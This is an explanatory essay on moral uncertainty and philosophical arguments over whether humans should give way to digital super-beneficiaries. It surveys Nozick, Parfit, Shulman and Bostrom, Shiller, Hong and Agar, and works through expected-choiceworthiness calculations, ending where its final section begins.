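# Moral Uncertainty and the Case for Replacing Humans with Digital Minds

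## What is the argument that humans should give way to happier digital minds?

Digital minds are minds that run on computer hardware instead of a biological brain. If some of them could be conscious, or have interests that matter in some other way, they would have moral claims on the same energy, land and materials that people live on. They might also get far more good out of those resources than people do. Some moral theories imply that digital minds should then have all of those resources. "Replacement" here means that humans cease to exist, or lose all resources, so that digital minds can use what humans would have used.

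Few people who take those theories seriously are certain of them. Someone can know all the relevant facts and still be unsure what she ought to do, because she does not know which moral theory is true. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. Whether such a person can accept replacement depends on how she should combine the theories she partly believes, and on what the case for replacement is. That case is older than any serious prospect of digital minds.

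### From the utility monster to the very large population

The argument began as an objection to utilitarianism, the theory that people ought to bring about the greatest total well-being. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagined "utility monsters", creatures that gain enormously more from any sacrifice than the people who make it lose. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone to be sacrificed to the monster, since each sacrifice raises the total. Nozick found this unacceptable. He then asked whether someone may kill a person and immediately create another who will be just as happy, since the total would not fall. Combining the two cases, with successors who are much happier than the people they replace, gives the outline of the argument for replacement.

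Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, thought the Utility Monster a poor test because nobody can imagine its life even dimly. For one creature to make better use of all mankind's resources than mankind does, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as a human life. Parfit also described an enormous population whose members have nothing but "muzak and potatoes" and whose lives are barely worth living. With enough such people, the sum of their happiness exceeds that of ten billion people who live extremely well. Parfit called this population "another Utility Monster", and one that we can imagine. On the total view, an outcome is as good as the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives in it, so the muzak-and-potatoes world is better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

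Stroppa, in *The Monstrous Conclusion*, sees no clear reason why the laws of nature should limit the welfare of a single blissful creature, and points out that the population Parfit needs is also hard to imagine. Whether Stroppa is right matters little to the argument for digital minds, because it can rely on very happy minds, a large number of minds, or both. A digital population could be vast and every member could live very well, so it need not have the poor quality of life that repels people in Parfit's example. Parfit also noted the practical obstacle that a great deal of any resource goes into bringing each human being up to the level where life begins to be worth living. Minds that needed fewer resources to run would reduce that overhead.

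### Super-beneficiaries

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) bring the thought experiment closer to a forecast. They replace the term "utility monster", which they consider pejorative, with two others. A super-beneficiary is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. A super-patient has superhuman moral status, so its interests would count for more than equally strong human interests. Super-patients are the more controversial idea, since many philosophers hold that humans already have full moral status and that nothing can exceed it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore rest most of their case on super-beneficiaries and the milder assumption that digital minds could have at least human moral status.

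Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths by which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. The most basic is copying. Anyone with the hardware can duplicate software exactly and quickly, so a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population does in centuries. Another path is that digital minds could need fewer resources to live, since they don't need human housing, transport or medicine. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as many months of life.

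Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. The extra speed takes more hardware, roughly in proportion at first, so it does not make each experienced year much cheaper. But it lets a single individual use far more resources, because a rich digital mind could buy another thousand years of life, which a rich human cannot do.

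Hedonic range is a more speculative path. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal or mating matters nearly as much per second, so evolution may have produced pains more intense than any pleasure. Engineers would not be bound by this asymmetry and might build minds whose pleasures are as good as the worst torments are bad. The remaining five paths are a better balance of pleasure over pain, preferences that are very easy to satisfy (such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist), unusually strong preferences, superhuman amounts of goods such as knowledge and friendship, and minds of whatever size yields the most well-being for their cost.

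Several of these are open to doubt. Arb Research, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, objects that copying has nothing to do with efficiency, since a large population may produce a lot of well-being in total and still produce it wastefully. This is correct, and it means that copying alone cannot make any mind a super-beneficiary. Copying still matters because it removes the limit on how many resources digital minds can use. A fixed number of contented programs needs a limited amount of electricity, but a population that doubles whenever hardware allows can always use more. Arb Research also finds little evidence that digital living would be cheap, beyond the falling price of hardware, and doubts that one mind's greatest pleasure could be more intense than another's.

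Shulman and Bostrom anticipate worries of this sort by arguing that there are many paths and only one needs to work. This is a good answer to doubts about a particular path, but it doesn't address a doubt that applies to all nine. They assume that software can have moral status, and if it can't, none of the paths works.

### Creating them, and living with them

Shulman and Bostrom then separate two questions. The first is how to regard the prospect of creating super-beneficiaries. Someone who thinks that good new lives add value to the world will find it immensely attractive and will regard a failure to act on it as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues, by contrast, that humans have a reason not to create super-beneficiaries, because once they existed they would have a dominant claim on scarce resources. People who think morality is about making people happy, rather than adding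 more happy people to the world, can also decline to create them.

The other question is what to do once super-beneficiaries exist, perhaps in great numbers. The objection that merely possible people have no claims no longer applies, because these beings already exist. Shulman and Bostrom think that simple utilitarianism, assuming everyone complies, straightforwardly implies that humans ought to transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful for something.

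Stroppa draws a similar distinction between fixed and variable populations. Nozick's utility monster takes resources from existing people, who suffer for it. Stroppa's Monstrous Conclusion is that for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single, supremely well-off being. Nobody has to lose anything in this case, because the two populations are alternatives. The total view implies both that the monster should get the resources and that the Monstrous Conclusion is true. Humans could likewise be replaced by transfer, in which living humans give up what they have, or by succession, in which humans stop having children and digital minds inherit the world.

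Egalitarian policies could also put pressure on humans to give way. Suppose a state pays every resident an equal basic income and digital minds qualify. As they multiply, the payment falls toward what a digital mind needs to live on, which is less than a human needs. If the state instead aims at equal benefit, the money goes to the digital mind, because a sum that would give a human one more day might give a digital mind a year. Arb Research answers that states already pay disabled citizens more than others without treating anyone unfairly, so they could pay humans more on grounds of need. That seems right, but it leaves open how long a state could afford to do so while the number of claimants kept growing.

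### A published defence of replacement

Unlike Shulman and Bostrom, Shiller (2017) recommends in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* that humanity perish, though only in a carefully limited form. Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with every morally relevant feature of natural ones, but without human defects such as ageing, cruelty and unfulfillable desires. The moral premise, called the Future Beneficence Principle, is that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if this changes who those future beings are.

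Most people already accept a counterpart to that principle. They think it wrong to enrich the present in ways that do far greater harm to the future, such as heating the climate, even though climate policy also affects who will be born. Shiller argues that we must accept both principles or neither. When a choice determines which individuals will exist, a duty not to make the future worse cannot be owed to any particular one of them. It must be a duty to prefer higher levels of well-being to lower ones, and that duty gives as much reason to improve the future as to avoid damaging it. Land, energy and effort are finite, and they would support better lives if they went to artificial creatures. Shiller therefore concludes that humans should arrange their own extinction once such creatures are possible.

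Shiller rules out force and suicide, and imagines humanity dwindling over generations alongside its artificial descendants. He leaves open whether any of this is a duty, and allows that a right to reproductive freedom may entitle people to refuse, but he calls stepping aside the "good and decent thing" to do. One objection is that human imperfection gives life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could include whatever imperfections make a life better. Another is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He replies that designing something new is probably easier than repairing humans, and that even a perfected human body needs a lot of food and space. A third is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial minds could be more diverse than people, and that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities anyway.

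A sceptic might object to the phrase "comparatively low cost". The last humans may well live in comfort, but anyone who values the continuation of humanity for its own sake will count its end as a very high cost, so the principle no longer applies. Shiller finds this attachment understandable but suspects it is a bias in favour of one's own kind. Shiller also concedes that readers may take the whole argument as a *reductio*, a reason to reject one of its assumptions. A reasonable person could be unsure how much weight to give that attachment and how much to give the argument.

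### Being unsure

A moral theory, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord use the term in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), ranks a person's options by their choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing each one. An axiology only ranks states of affairs as better or worse overall. Greaves and Ord stress this difference in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* (2017). The total view is an axiology, so a person can accept it and still believe that she may not do certain things, even to bring about the better outcome. Total utilitarianism is a moral theory that adds to the total view a requirement to bring about the best available outcome. If super-beneficiaries are as efficient as Shulman and Bostrom expect, the total view implies that a world given over to them would be better, but only something like total utilitarianism implies that people ought to bring that world about.

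A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, in this case that a moral theory is true. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in total utilitarianism thinks it has a 60% chance of being true and gives its rivals a combined 40%.

There are good reasons to keep such numbers well below 1. MacAskill and colleagues point out that ethics is difficult, that equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and that people tend to be overconfident. Experimental subjects who say they are 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. For axiologies in particular, Greaves and Ord cite impossibility theorems showing that any view that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has some other unwelcome implication.

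Nozick gave a further reason that applies directly to super-beneficiaries. One theory might forbid ever sacrificing a person for another's benefit, while another might allow it only for the benefit of higher beings. Both give the same verdict in every case anyone has faced, because no one has encountered a higher being. Moral intuitions developed from dealings among humans, so they are weakest as evidence in cases involving digital minds.

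This uncertainty might seem to protect humanity, because handing everything over to digital minds would stake everything on one moral theory. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which such a gamble looks reckless. Susan, a doctor, has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. If Anne gets the whole vial, she lives with 50 units of welfare and Charlotte dies. If Charlotte gets it, she lives with 100 units and Anne dies. If Susan splits the drug, each lives with 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as a human's. If it counts for nothing, splitting achieves 49 units out of a possible 50. If it counts as much as a human's, splitting achieves 98 out of a possible 100. Splitting is slightly wrong either way, but it seems to be what Susan should do, because giving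 the whole vial to either patient risks a grave wrong.

The example depends on a middle option that is nearly best on both views, and it does not settle how to handle moral uncertainty in general. Shulman and Bostrom note that, under some methods for handling it, a person might have to spend all resources on super-beneficiaries even though she thinks this is probably not the best use of them. They find it more plausible that she should set some resources aside for existing humans, even if she thinks super-beneficiaries would probably use them better.

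### Policies A, B and C

Shulman and Bostrom propose their own middle option for digital minds. They compare three policies. Each score here is a share of the best score available from the same point of view.

| Policy | Resources to humans | Resources to super-beneficiaries | Score on the total view | Score from an ordinary human perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | near 0 | 100% |
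| B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| C | 0.01% | 99.99% | about 99.99% | 90% or more |

The two figures for C are Shulman and Bostrom's, and the others follow from the set-up. On the total view, value grows in proportion to resources, because more resources mean more good lives. Suppose that super-beneficiaries get *k* times as much well-being from each unit of resources as humans do. If B is worth 1, then A is worth 1/*k* and C is worth 0.9999 + 0.0001/*k*. With *k* at 120, as in the energy illustration, A is worth about 0.8% of B, and C just over 99.99%.

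The human score needs a different explanation, since 0.01% of the resources yields 90% of the value. Shulman and Bostrom appeal to the wealth that digital minds would make possible, which would be many orders of magnitude more than exists now. If it came to a million times what humanity has now, the reserved share would still be a hundred times what humanity has now. Arb Research complains that Shulman and Bostrom don't explain how they get from there to 90%, and supposes that they rely on diminishing returns, meaning that past a very high standard of living, more wealth does little for anyone. Arb adds that Bostrom had earlier raised the possibility of new ways for humans to reach very high well-being that would require a lot of resources, which would lower the 90% figure.

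The 90% figure also depends on how a human-centred theory, meaning any theory that ranks outcomes by how well humans fare, defines faring well. If it means good lives for a roughly constant number of people, 90% is believable. If every additional happy human counts, as on a total view restricted to humans, returns hardly diminish and C might be worth only about 0.01% of A.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) repeat the three policies with the same scores and suggest some minimum shares for humanity, which they consider harder to defend the more generous they are. One is a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, or 0.0008% for eight billion people, which is less than a tenth of what C provides. Another is 10% for humanity as a whole, which is a thousand times what C provides and, on the total view, sacrifices about a tenth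 of all value. The 0.01% in C is therefore an illustration, and much of its appeal comes from how little a believer in the total view gives up by accepting it.

Shulman and Bostrom favour making C more likely and both A and B less likely. Hedging against moral error is one of their reasons, along with moral pluralism, game theory and political realism. They think such an arrangement would be harder to keep stable than to describe. The three policies and their scores are the running example from here on, and each procedure for deciding under moral uncertainty has to choose one of the policies.

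## Which moral theories actually object to replacement?

Moral uncertainty can protect humans only if a person takes seriously some theory that ranks other policies above policy B, which gives super-beneficiaries everything. Someone who divides her credence among five theories that all favour B has no reason to hedge. On a welfarist axiology, only well-being makes outcomes better or worse. Hong (2024) argues in *Group prioritarianism* that almost every established axiology of this kind favours B, not just total utilitarianism.

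Hong opposes replacement. He takes it as given that sacrificing humanity to a utility monster would be wrong, and looks for a welfarist theory that explains why. He also assumes it is certain that digital minds can have well-being, because he wants to know whether the case for humans still holds if they do.

### One human at a time

Suppose the resources that sustain one happy human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the well-being. Under Hong's principle of Beneficent Replacement, replacing any happy human with ten such beings results in a better population.

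If all the universe's resources support 100 humans, then according to the principle, replacing one of them with ten super-beneficiaries makes the future better. Replacing a second human with ten more improves it again. After 100 exchanges there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If each population is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the last population is the best of all. Anyone who wants to stop earlier, at fifty humans or at one, has to explain why the next exchange would not be an improvement.

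Most theories offer no such explanation. If each human has one unit of well-being, each exchange removes 1 unit and adds 1,000, so the total view favours it. On the average view, the first exchange raises average well-being from 1 to about 10, and later ones bring it closer to 100. Variable value theories, which Greaves describes in *Population axiology*, multiply average well-being by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. Each exchange raises both the average and the population size, so these theories favour it too.

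Prioritarianism favors replacement even though it gives more weight to benefits for those who are worse off. In Hong's example, the value of an outcome is the sum of the square roots of everyone's well-being. A human contributes 1 and a super-beneficiary 10, so replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries replaces a contribution of 1 with 100. Even if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, ten beings at that level would contribute more than one. A prioritarian might reserve some resources for humans if the number of super-beneficiaries were fixed, but the same resources could always create more of them.

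Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount, α, from each person's well-being before adding it up, so lives barely worth living make the world worse. In this example, an exchange adds 999 − 9α, which is positive whenever α is below 111. If α were higher than that, even a super-beneficiary's life would make the world worse. The theory would then favour a world with nobody in it, as Hong points out.

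### Neither better nor worse

Strong person-affecting views block the argument. On these views, one outcome is better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for some person. Hong adds the assumption that existing is neither better nor worse for someone than never existing. On this assumption, the ten super-beneficiaries gain nothing from an exchange, since they would not have existed without it. A future human who is never born also loses nothing.

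Hong shows that the two populations can't be equally good. Suppose one of the new super-beneficiaries, "Super Siri", could have 100 times more well-being without making anyone worse off. That would be an improvement. If the populations with and without Super Siri were equally good, the improved population would have to be better than the one without her. But the view rules this out, because nobody is better off in the improved population than in the one without her. The two original populations must therefore be incomparable, so on this view the goodness of outcomes gives no reason to prefer a human future to a digital one.

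People who are already alive have a stronger objection, because creating super-beneficiaries could make them worse off. Shulman and Bostrom observe that this objection probably does not extend to later generations. Such a large decision would change which humans are born, so the people who eventually lost their resources would owe their existence to it. A slow handover could therefore avoid the objection entirely. The philosopher Ralf Bader holds a version of the view that compares populations only when they are the same size. Hong's exchanges each add nine beings, so Bader's view does not rank them, but it would presumably favour exchanging one human for one super-beneficiary.

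Few people can accept a strong person-affecting view in other cases. Hong compares two policies. The first gives present people 100 units and future people 100. The second gives present people 110 and a different set of future people only 50. On the strong view, the second policy is not worse, because it harms nobody. People who find this intolerable usually adopt a weaker view that treats effects on particular people as one consideration among several. But the other considerations include total and average well-being, which favour replacement.

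Shiller relies on much the same thought. His argument can rest on the claim that if someone is going to inherit the Earth, it should be whoever would live best. It does not require that extra happy beings add value to the world. He compares the claim to Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should select the child they expect to have the best life. Many people who reject the total view would find Shiller's claim hard to deny.

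### Fairness to groups

Hong's own theory, group prioritarianism, applies the prioritarian idea to groups instead of individuals. One of his motivating cases is a choice between a reserve for the last 100 polar bears, who would each have 5 units of well-being a year, and a shopping mall that would give 1,000 humans 1 extra unit each. The mall produces twice as much well-being, yet many people would choose the reserve. Hong's explanation is that well-being adds more value when it goes to a group that has less of it. For humans and super-beneficiaries, the value of an outcome *X* is

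*O*(*X*) = *g*(*w*ₛ(*x*ₛ)) + *g*(*w*ₕ(*x*ₕ))

Here *x*ₛ and *x*ₕ are the percentages of all resources that go to super-beneficiaries and to humans, and each *w* converts a group's resources into its total well-being. The function *g* converts that well-being into value and is concave, so it rises more and more slowly.

Suppose that super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and that *g* is the square root. The best division maximizes √(1000*x*ₛ) + √*x*ₕ, where the percentages *x*ₛ and *x*ₕ add up to 100. At that division, a small transfer in either direction makes no difference to the total, which happens when *x*ₛ is 1,000 times *x*ₕ. Humans get 1/1,001 of everything, or about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient, the human share would be about 0.01%, which Hong notes is policy C.

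Replacing the square root with a natural logarithm would give humans half. The logarithm of 1000*x*ₛ is the logarithm of 1,000 plus the logarithm of *x*ₛ, so efficiency only adds a constant and doesn't affect the best division. A cube root would give humans about 3%. Hong chose the square root because it is simple, and the theory doesn't determine which function is right, so the match with policy C is a coincidence of two illustrative numbers.

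The choice of function also determines how bad B is under the theory. With the square root and an efficiency of 1,000, the best division scores 316.4 and B scores 316.2, so leaving humans with nothing loses about 0.05% of the available value. Policy A, which gives humans everything, scores 10. With the logarithm, a group that has no well-being scores minus infinity, so both A and B are infinitely bad. A believer in group prioritarianism might therefore regard the end of humanity as a negligible loss or an infinite one, depending on the function, and this matters to any procedure that considers how much is at stake under each theory.

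Awkwardly, the formula can give a world a higher value when oppression creates a new group. A single group with 1,000 units of well-being is worth √1000, or about 31.6. If mildly oppressing everyone who is bald splits it into two groups, with slightly under 500 units for the bald and 500 for the rest, the two together are worth about 44.7. Hong avoids this by treating populations that contain different groups as incomparable, but then creating a group through oppression doesn't make the world worse either.

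Humanity already exists, so the options are a world with humans alone, a world that humans and super-beneficiaries share, and a world in which super-beneficiaries replace humans. Under this rule, Hong can rank sharing above replacement because those two worlds contain the same groups, but he cannot rank a world with humans alone above or below either of them. Group prioritarianism therefore gives no reason to create super-beneficiaries and no reason to refrain, but once they exist, it requires leaving something for humans.

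### What counts as a group?

The theory depends heavily on how one divides beings into groups. If every individual is a separate group, it becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If everyone belongs to one group, it becomes the total view or something close to it. In both cases humans lose their share. Hong suggests that a division matters morally when it helps explain large differences in well-being, as the division between humans and super-beneficiaries would. But someone could misuse that test by defining a group as everyone who is exactly as well off as Bob.

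Hong answers that nobody can settle which groups matter without consulting judgements about which distributions are better. It is obviously not better to transfer well-being to people just because they are exactly as well off as Bob, so people at Bob's level are not a relevant group. Hong compares this to David Lewis's account of statements about what would have happened. Lewis explains these statements in terms of how similar other possible worlds are to ours, and he lets our judgements about the statements guide our judgements of similarity.

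This is a respectable method, but if we count humans as a group partly because we are already convinced that they should keep something, the theory cannot provide much independent evidence for that conviction. Someone who is unsure about replacement should also be unsure whether humans are a group.

Digital minds may also form many groups. Shulman and Bostrom expect some to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. Under the logarithmic function, humans get half only if all super-beneficiaries count as one group. If they formed 99 equally efficient groups, humans would get 1%.

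Hong considers two further objections. The first is that the theory makes ancient history relevant to trivial choices, since whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to someone equally well off elsewhere could depend on how well Egyptians lived under the pharaohs. Hong welcomes this, because it also explains why people might owe reparations to a group that is no longer worse off. The second objection involves a few fabulously happy royals and an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If the larger group's total well-being is high enough, the theory can imply that we should create one more royal with a mediocre life rather than double the well-being of everyone in the larger group. Hong could avoid this result by using a variable value theory within each group, though that theory has its own problems. Hong could also accept the result, but many people will find that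 about as hard as accepting replacement.

### Rights, ties and bargains

The other objections come from theories on which something besides well-being matters. Deontological theories limit what people may do to one another, even for the sake of a better outcome. Shulman and Bostrom note that these theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as wrong. Someone who accepts these limits could agree with how Hong's sequence ranks outcomes at every step and still refuse to take anyone's house.

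Rights of this kind protect what people already own. They do less to secure state aid or unclaimed natural resources, to which super-beneficiaries might have stronger claims. They also permit people to leave voluntarily, so the gradual, unforced extinction that Shiller recommends need not violate anyone's rights. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes equivalence views, on which extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad, from further-loss views, on which the loss of humanity's future is bad as well. Rights alone support only an equivalence view. Hong mentions a possible reason to go further, which is that people may have reason to preserve an existing valuable thing even when they could replace it with a more valuable one. G. A. Cohen, Samuel Scheffler and Jacob Nebel have explored this idea in different ways.

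Special ties might also justify an objection. Parents put their own children first and states put their own citizens first, even when outsiders are needier, so humans might be entitled to put humans first. Bernard Williams defended a loyalty of this kind. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people once defended racial oppression in similar terms. They add that if the tie is to a community rather than a species, it will come to include digital minds that work as advisers and assistants, perhaps ahead of distant human strangers.

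*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) expresses this idea as a formula. An agent should weight each being's well-being by how connected that being is to the agent's own identity, meaning the agent's pattern of memories, relationships and values, and then add up the results. A public official should instead weight well-being by connection to the community's pattern. On this view, a mayor of Chicago should not sell the city's parks to power a machine that feels bliss thousands of times more intense than any human joy, because the machine has no part in the city's life.

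Hendrycks argues that this also prevents replacement by trillions of barely happy AIs. In the simplest version of the formula, a pattern consists of separate pieces of information, and the carriers of each piece share credit for it equally. Each piece then contributes its weight multiplied by the average well-being of its carriers, so adding barely happy copies lowers the score.

Super-beneficiaries, however, would raise that average. Suppose that humans have 1 unit each, super-beneficiaries have 100, and super-beneficiaries carry 2% of the community's pattern, perhaps its language and some of its history. A world of humans alone scores 1, and one of super-beneficiaries alone scores 2. A shared world in which they vastly outnumber humans scores almost 3, because humans keep the other 98% of the pattern alive. The formula favours something like policy C, but it also ranks B above a world with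 humans alone. Hendrycks allows that there may be better measures of connectedness, and a measure that gave super-beneficiaries a much smaller part of the pattern would rank the humans-only world above B.

Contractarian theories derive fair shares from the agreement that self-interested parties would reach. Shulman and Bostrom note that such a theory might entitle humans to a far larger share than digital minds if humans had far more power. They also think this comes close to "might makes right". Such a theory would protect humans only while they had something to bargain with.

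### Agar's case for never creating them

Nicholas Agar thinks the moral mistake occurs before any conflict over resources begins. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) discusses "post-persons", beings with higher moral status than ordinary people, or super-patients in Shulman and Bostrom's terms. He boldly infers from just three known levels of status that such beings are possible. Rocks have none, sentient animals have some and persons have more, so it would be surprising if the vast range of mental powers above ours contained no further level. In *The Perils of Post-Persons*, Sparrow (2012) thinks this conclusion is easier to reach if moral status depends on a being's interests, since beings that lived for hundreds of centuries or felt unimaginable pleasures would have interests that we lack. That version of the argument makes post-persons more like super-beneficiaries.

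Agar assumes that post-persons would treat humans exactly as they deserve, but he thinks humans would suffer anyway. Most people accept sacrificing a person only in a "supreme emergency", such as sending a few workers to their deaths to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. They reject it in a "supreme opportunity", where the aim is a great benefit, so they forbid lethal medical research on people, however useful, but allow it on monkeys. Agar concludes that people are probably protected by having the highest status of anyone involved, and post-persons would take that position away. Post-persons might be entitled to experiment on humans to cure their own diseases. Humans would then have no complaint against the post-persons, only against whoever had created them. Agar thinks we should not risk creating such needy beings, since nobody has a duty to do so.

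Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, finds a gap in Agar's argument. Agar expects that post-persons would not compensate humans, because people give animals so little in return for what they take. But people often mistreat animals, while Agar assumes that post-persons would never mistreat humans. Perhaps justice would require post-persons to compensate humans for whatever they took.

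Douglas also argues that the value of post-persons' lives could outweigh the harm. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add persons to a world of animals. The animals would be worse off, but it isn't clear that creating persons would be wrong. This reply works only if the value of good new lives gives us a reason to create them. Agar denies that anyone has a duty to create post-persons, but he doesn't consider whether the value of their lives might still count in favour of doing so. On a strong person-affecting view, it would not. Conklin (2023) reaches Agar's conclusion from anti-natalism, the view that bringing new beings into existence is wrong, and argues that AI super-beneficiaries would endanger humanity's survival and their own.

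Agar objects to creating post-persons but accepts their claims after that. So even if he is right, his argument protects humans only until post-persons are created. Strong person-affecting views likewise stop protecting humans once post-persons exist.

| Theory | Creating super-beneficiaries | Policy B, once they exist |
|---|---|---|
| Total, average, variable value, prioritarian and critical-level views | In favour, if their lives are good enough | In favour, as long as resources can create more of them or make them happier |
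| Strong person-affecting views | No reason to; a reason not to if existing people would lose | In favour, if the view adds up gains and losses among existing beings |
| Group prioritarianism | Neither better nor worse | Against, with a human share that depends on *g* |
| Rights and property | No objection in itself | Against taking; allows giving |
| Preserving existing value | No objection unless it displaces humans | Against |
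| Special ties | Against, if it would cost one's own community | Against, but less so as digital minds join the community |
| Contractarian views | Depends on the effect on human bargaining power | Against, while humans have bargaining power |
| Agar's argument | Against | Humans may have to give way |

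## What does maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommend?

The standard proposal for deciding under moral uncertainty borrows a method that people already use for risk. Someone who is unsure which theory is true takes an option's choiceworthiness on each theory, multiplies it by her credence in that theory, and adds up the results. She then chooses the option with the highest total. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend this rule, which they call maximizing expected choiceworthiness. If *P*(*T*ⱼ) is her credence in theory *T*ⱼ, and *c*ⱼ(*X*) is the choiceworthiness of option *X* on that theory, then the expected choiceworthiness of *X* is

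*EC*(*X*) = *P*(*T*₁) × *c*₁(*X*) + *P*(*T*₂) × *c*₂(*X*) + … + *P*(*T*ₙ) × *c*ₙ(*X*)

*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to do the right thing with the money. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial theory, on which giving it to a malaria charity scores 1,000 and giving it to her family scores 10. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that puts family first, on which the charity scores 40 and her family 60. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40, or 424. For her family it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60, or 40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness therefore recommends the charity, even though she thinks the family-first theory is more likely, because only 20 points are at stake on that theory, against 990 on the other.

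The calculation makes sense only if each theory gives a meaningful size to the differences between options, and if those sizes are comparable across theories. Some moralities fail the first condition, such as the Ten Commandments, which, as Makins points out, contain no measure of how much worse it is to covet than to work on the Sabbath. The second condition is harder to meet, and the result depends heavily on how one meets it. The calculations below use one natural scale, on which every theory gives the same value to a given amount of human well-being.

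### Why treat moral doubt like other doubt?

The rule is modelled on expected utility theory, the standard account of choice when the facts are uncertain. Nobody should accept a coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £1,000 on tails, even though the two results are equally likely. Greaves and Ord point out that people lock their bicycles even when the chance of theft on a given day is below 5%, because locking up is a minor inconvenience compared with losing the bicycle. In both cases, a sensible person considers how likely each possibility is and how much is at stake.

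MacAskill and colleagues argue that this carries over to ethics. A fundamental moral theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so it seems odd to speak of its chances as we speak of the chance of rain. They answer with a case from mathematics. The thousandth decimal digit of π either is or is not a 7, and it could not have been otherwise, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is.

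They also describe Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what it takes to be a person in the moral sense. If the two kinds of doubt required different methods, it could be extremely important for her to find out which kind she had before deciding, which seems absurd. Anyone thinking about digital minds may be in a similar position, since doubts about whether a program has interests that matter are partly about the program and partly about morality.

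A simpler approach is to follow the theory one finds most probable. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in total utilitarianism would then choose policy B and give everything to super-beneficiaries. If her credence fell to 0.4 and the rest went to a human-centred theory, she would choose policy A and give super-beneficiaries nothing. She would never choose policy C, the compromise that reserves 0.01% for humans, because neither theory ranks it first. MacAskill and Ord also object that this approach's recommendations depend on how one counts theories. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival, and then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions, which she finds equally plausible. She now has a credence of 0.3 in each version, so the rival becomes her favourite theory, though she has learned nothing in its favour.

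Expected choiceworthiness does not have this problem, and it can favour a compromise. For Susan, the doctor with one vial and two patients, giving the whole vial to either patient has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, while splitting it has one of 73.5. But in this case choosing the wrong patient loses 50 units on either view, so the stakes are equal. With replacement, the stakes could be unequal because the population of digital minds could be enormous.

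### How the total view can win at low credence

Greaves and Ord work out what the rule implies for someone who is unsure how to value populations of different sizes. They find that if this person has any credence above zero in the total view, the option that is better on that view usually has the higher expected value when enough people are involved. They call this overpowering, which happens when a theory that someone thinks unlikely decides the choice because far more is at stake on that theory than on its rivals.

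Their simplest case adds one person whose life is good but below average. Suppose that *N* people have 100 units of well-being each and the newcomer would have 50. On the total view, the addition is worth 50 units whatever *N* is. On the average view, it makes things worse by 50/(*N* + 1), which shrinks as the population grows. With a credence of 1% in the total view and 99% in the average view, and with a unit counting equally on both, adding the person has positive expected value once *N* reaches 99. If each unit on the average view counted a million times as much, *N* would have to reach about 99 million. Rescaling the theories changes the population size at which the total view determines the recommendation, but there will always be such a size unless the scale itself shifts as the population grows.

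The total view also overpowers its rivals in two larger decisions, about human extinction and settling space. In each, people alive at the time can give up some well-being so that many more people will live later. On rival views that count against the sacrifice, the loss is limited because only so many people give up well-being. On the total view, the gain grows without limit as the number of future people increases. Greaves and Ord observe that the total view still overpowers these rivals when the sacrifice has only a small chance of success, provided the possible population is large enough.

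Strictly, the view that prevails is a critical-level view, which subtracts a fixed amount from the value of each life. The total view is the special case where that amount is zero. Someone with a credence of 40% in the total view and 10% in a view that subtracts α behaves as though she had a credence of 50% in a view that subtracts α/5. This averaging could reverse the result if the additional lives were mediocre, since each one might then count as a loss. It matters much less for super-beneficiaries, whose lives could be far above any plausible critical level.

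Greaves and Ord limit the result in two ways that matter for replacement. It covers only theories that rank every pair of outcomes, so it doesn't apply to the strong person-affecting views on which a human future and a digital one are incomparable. It also concerns only which outcomes are better, so it leaves room for moral limits on how people may bring them about. But someone unsure about those limits needs a way to weigh that doubt too, and MacAskill and colleagues would have her do so by maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

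### Would it happen with realistic numbers?

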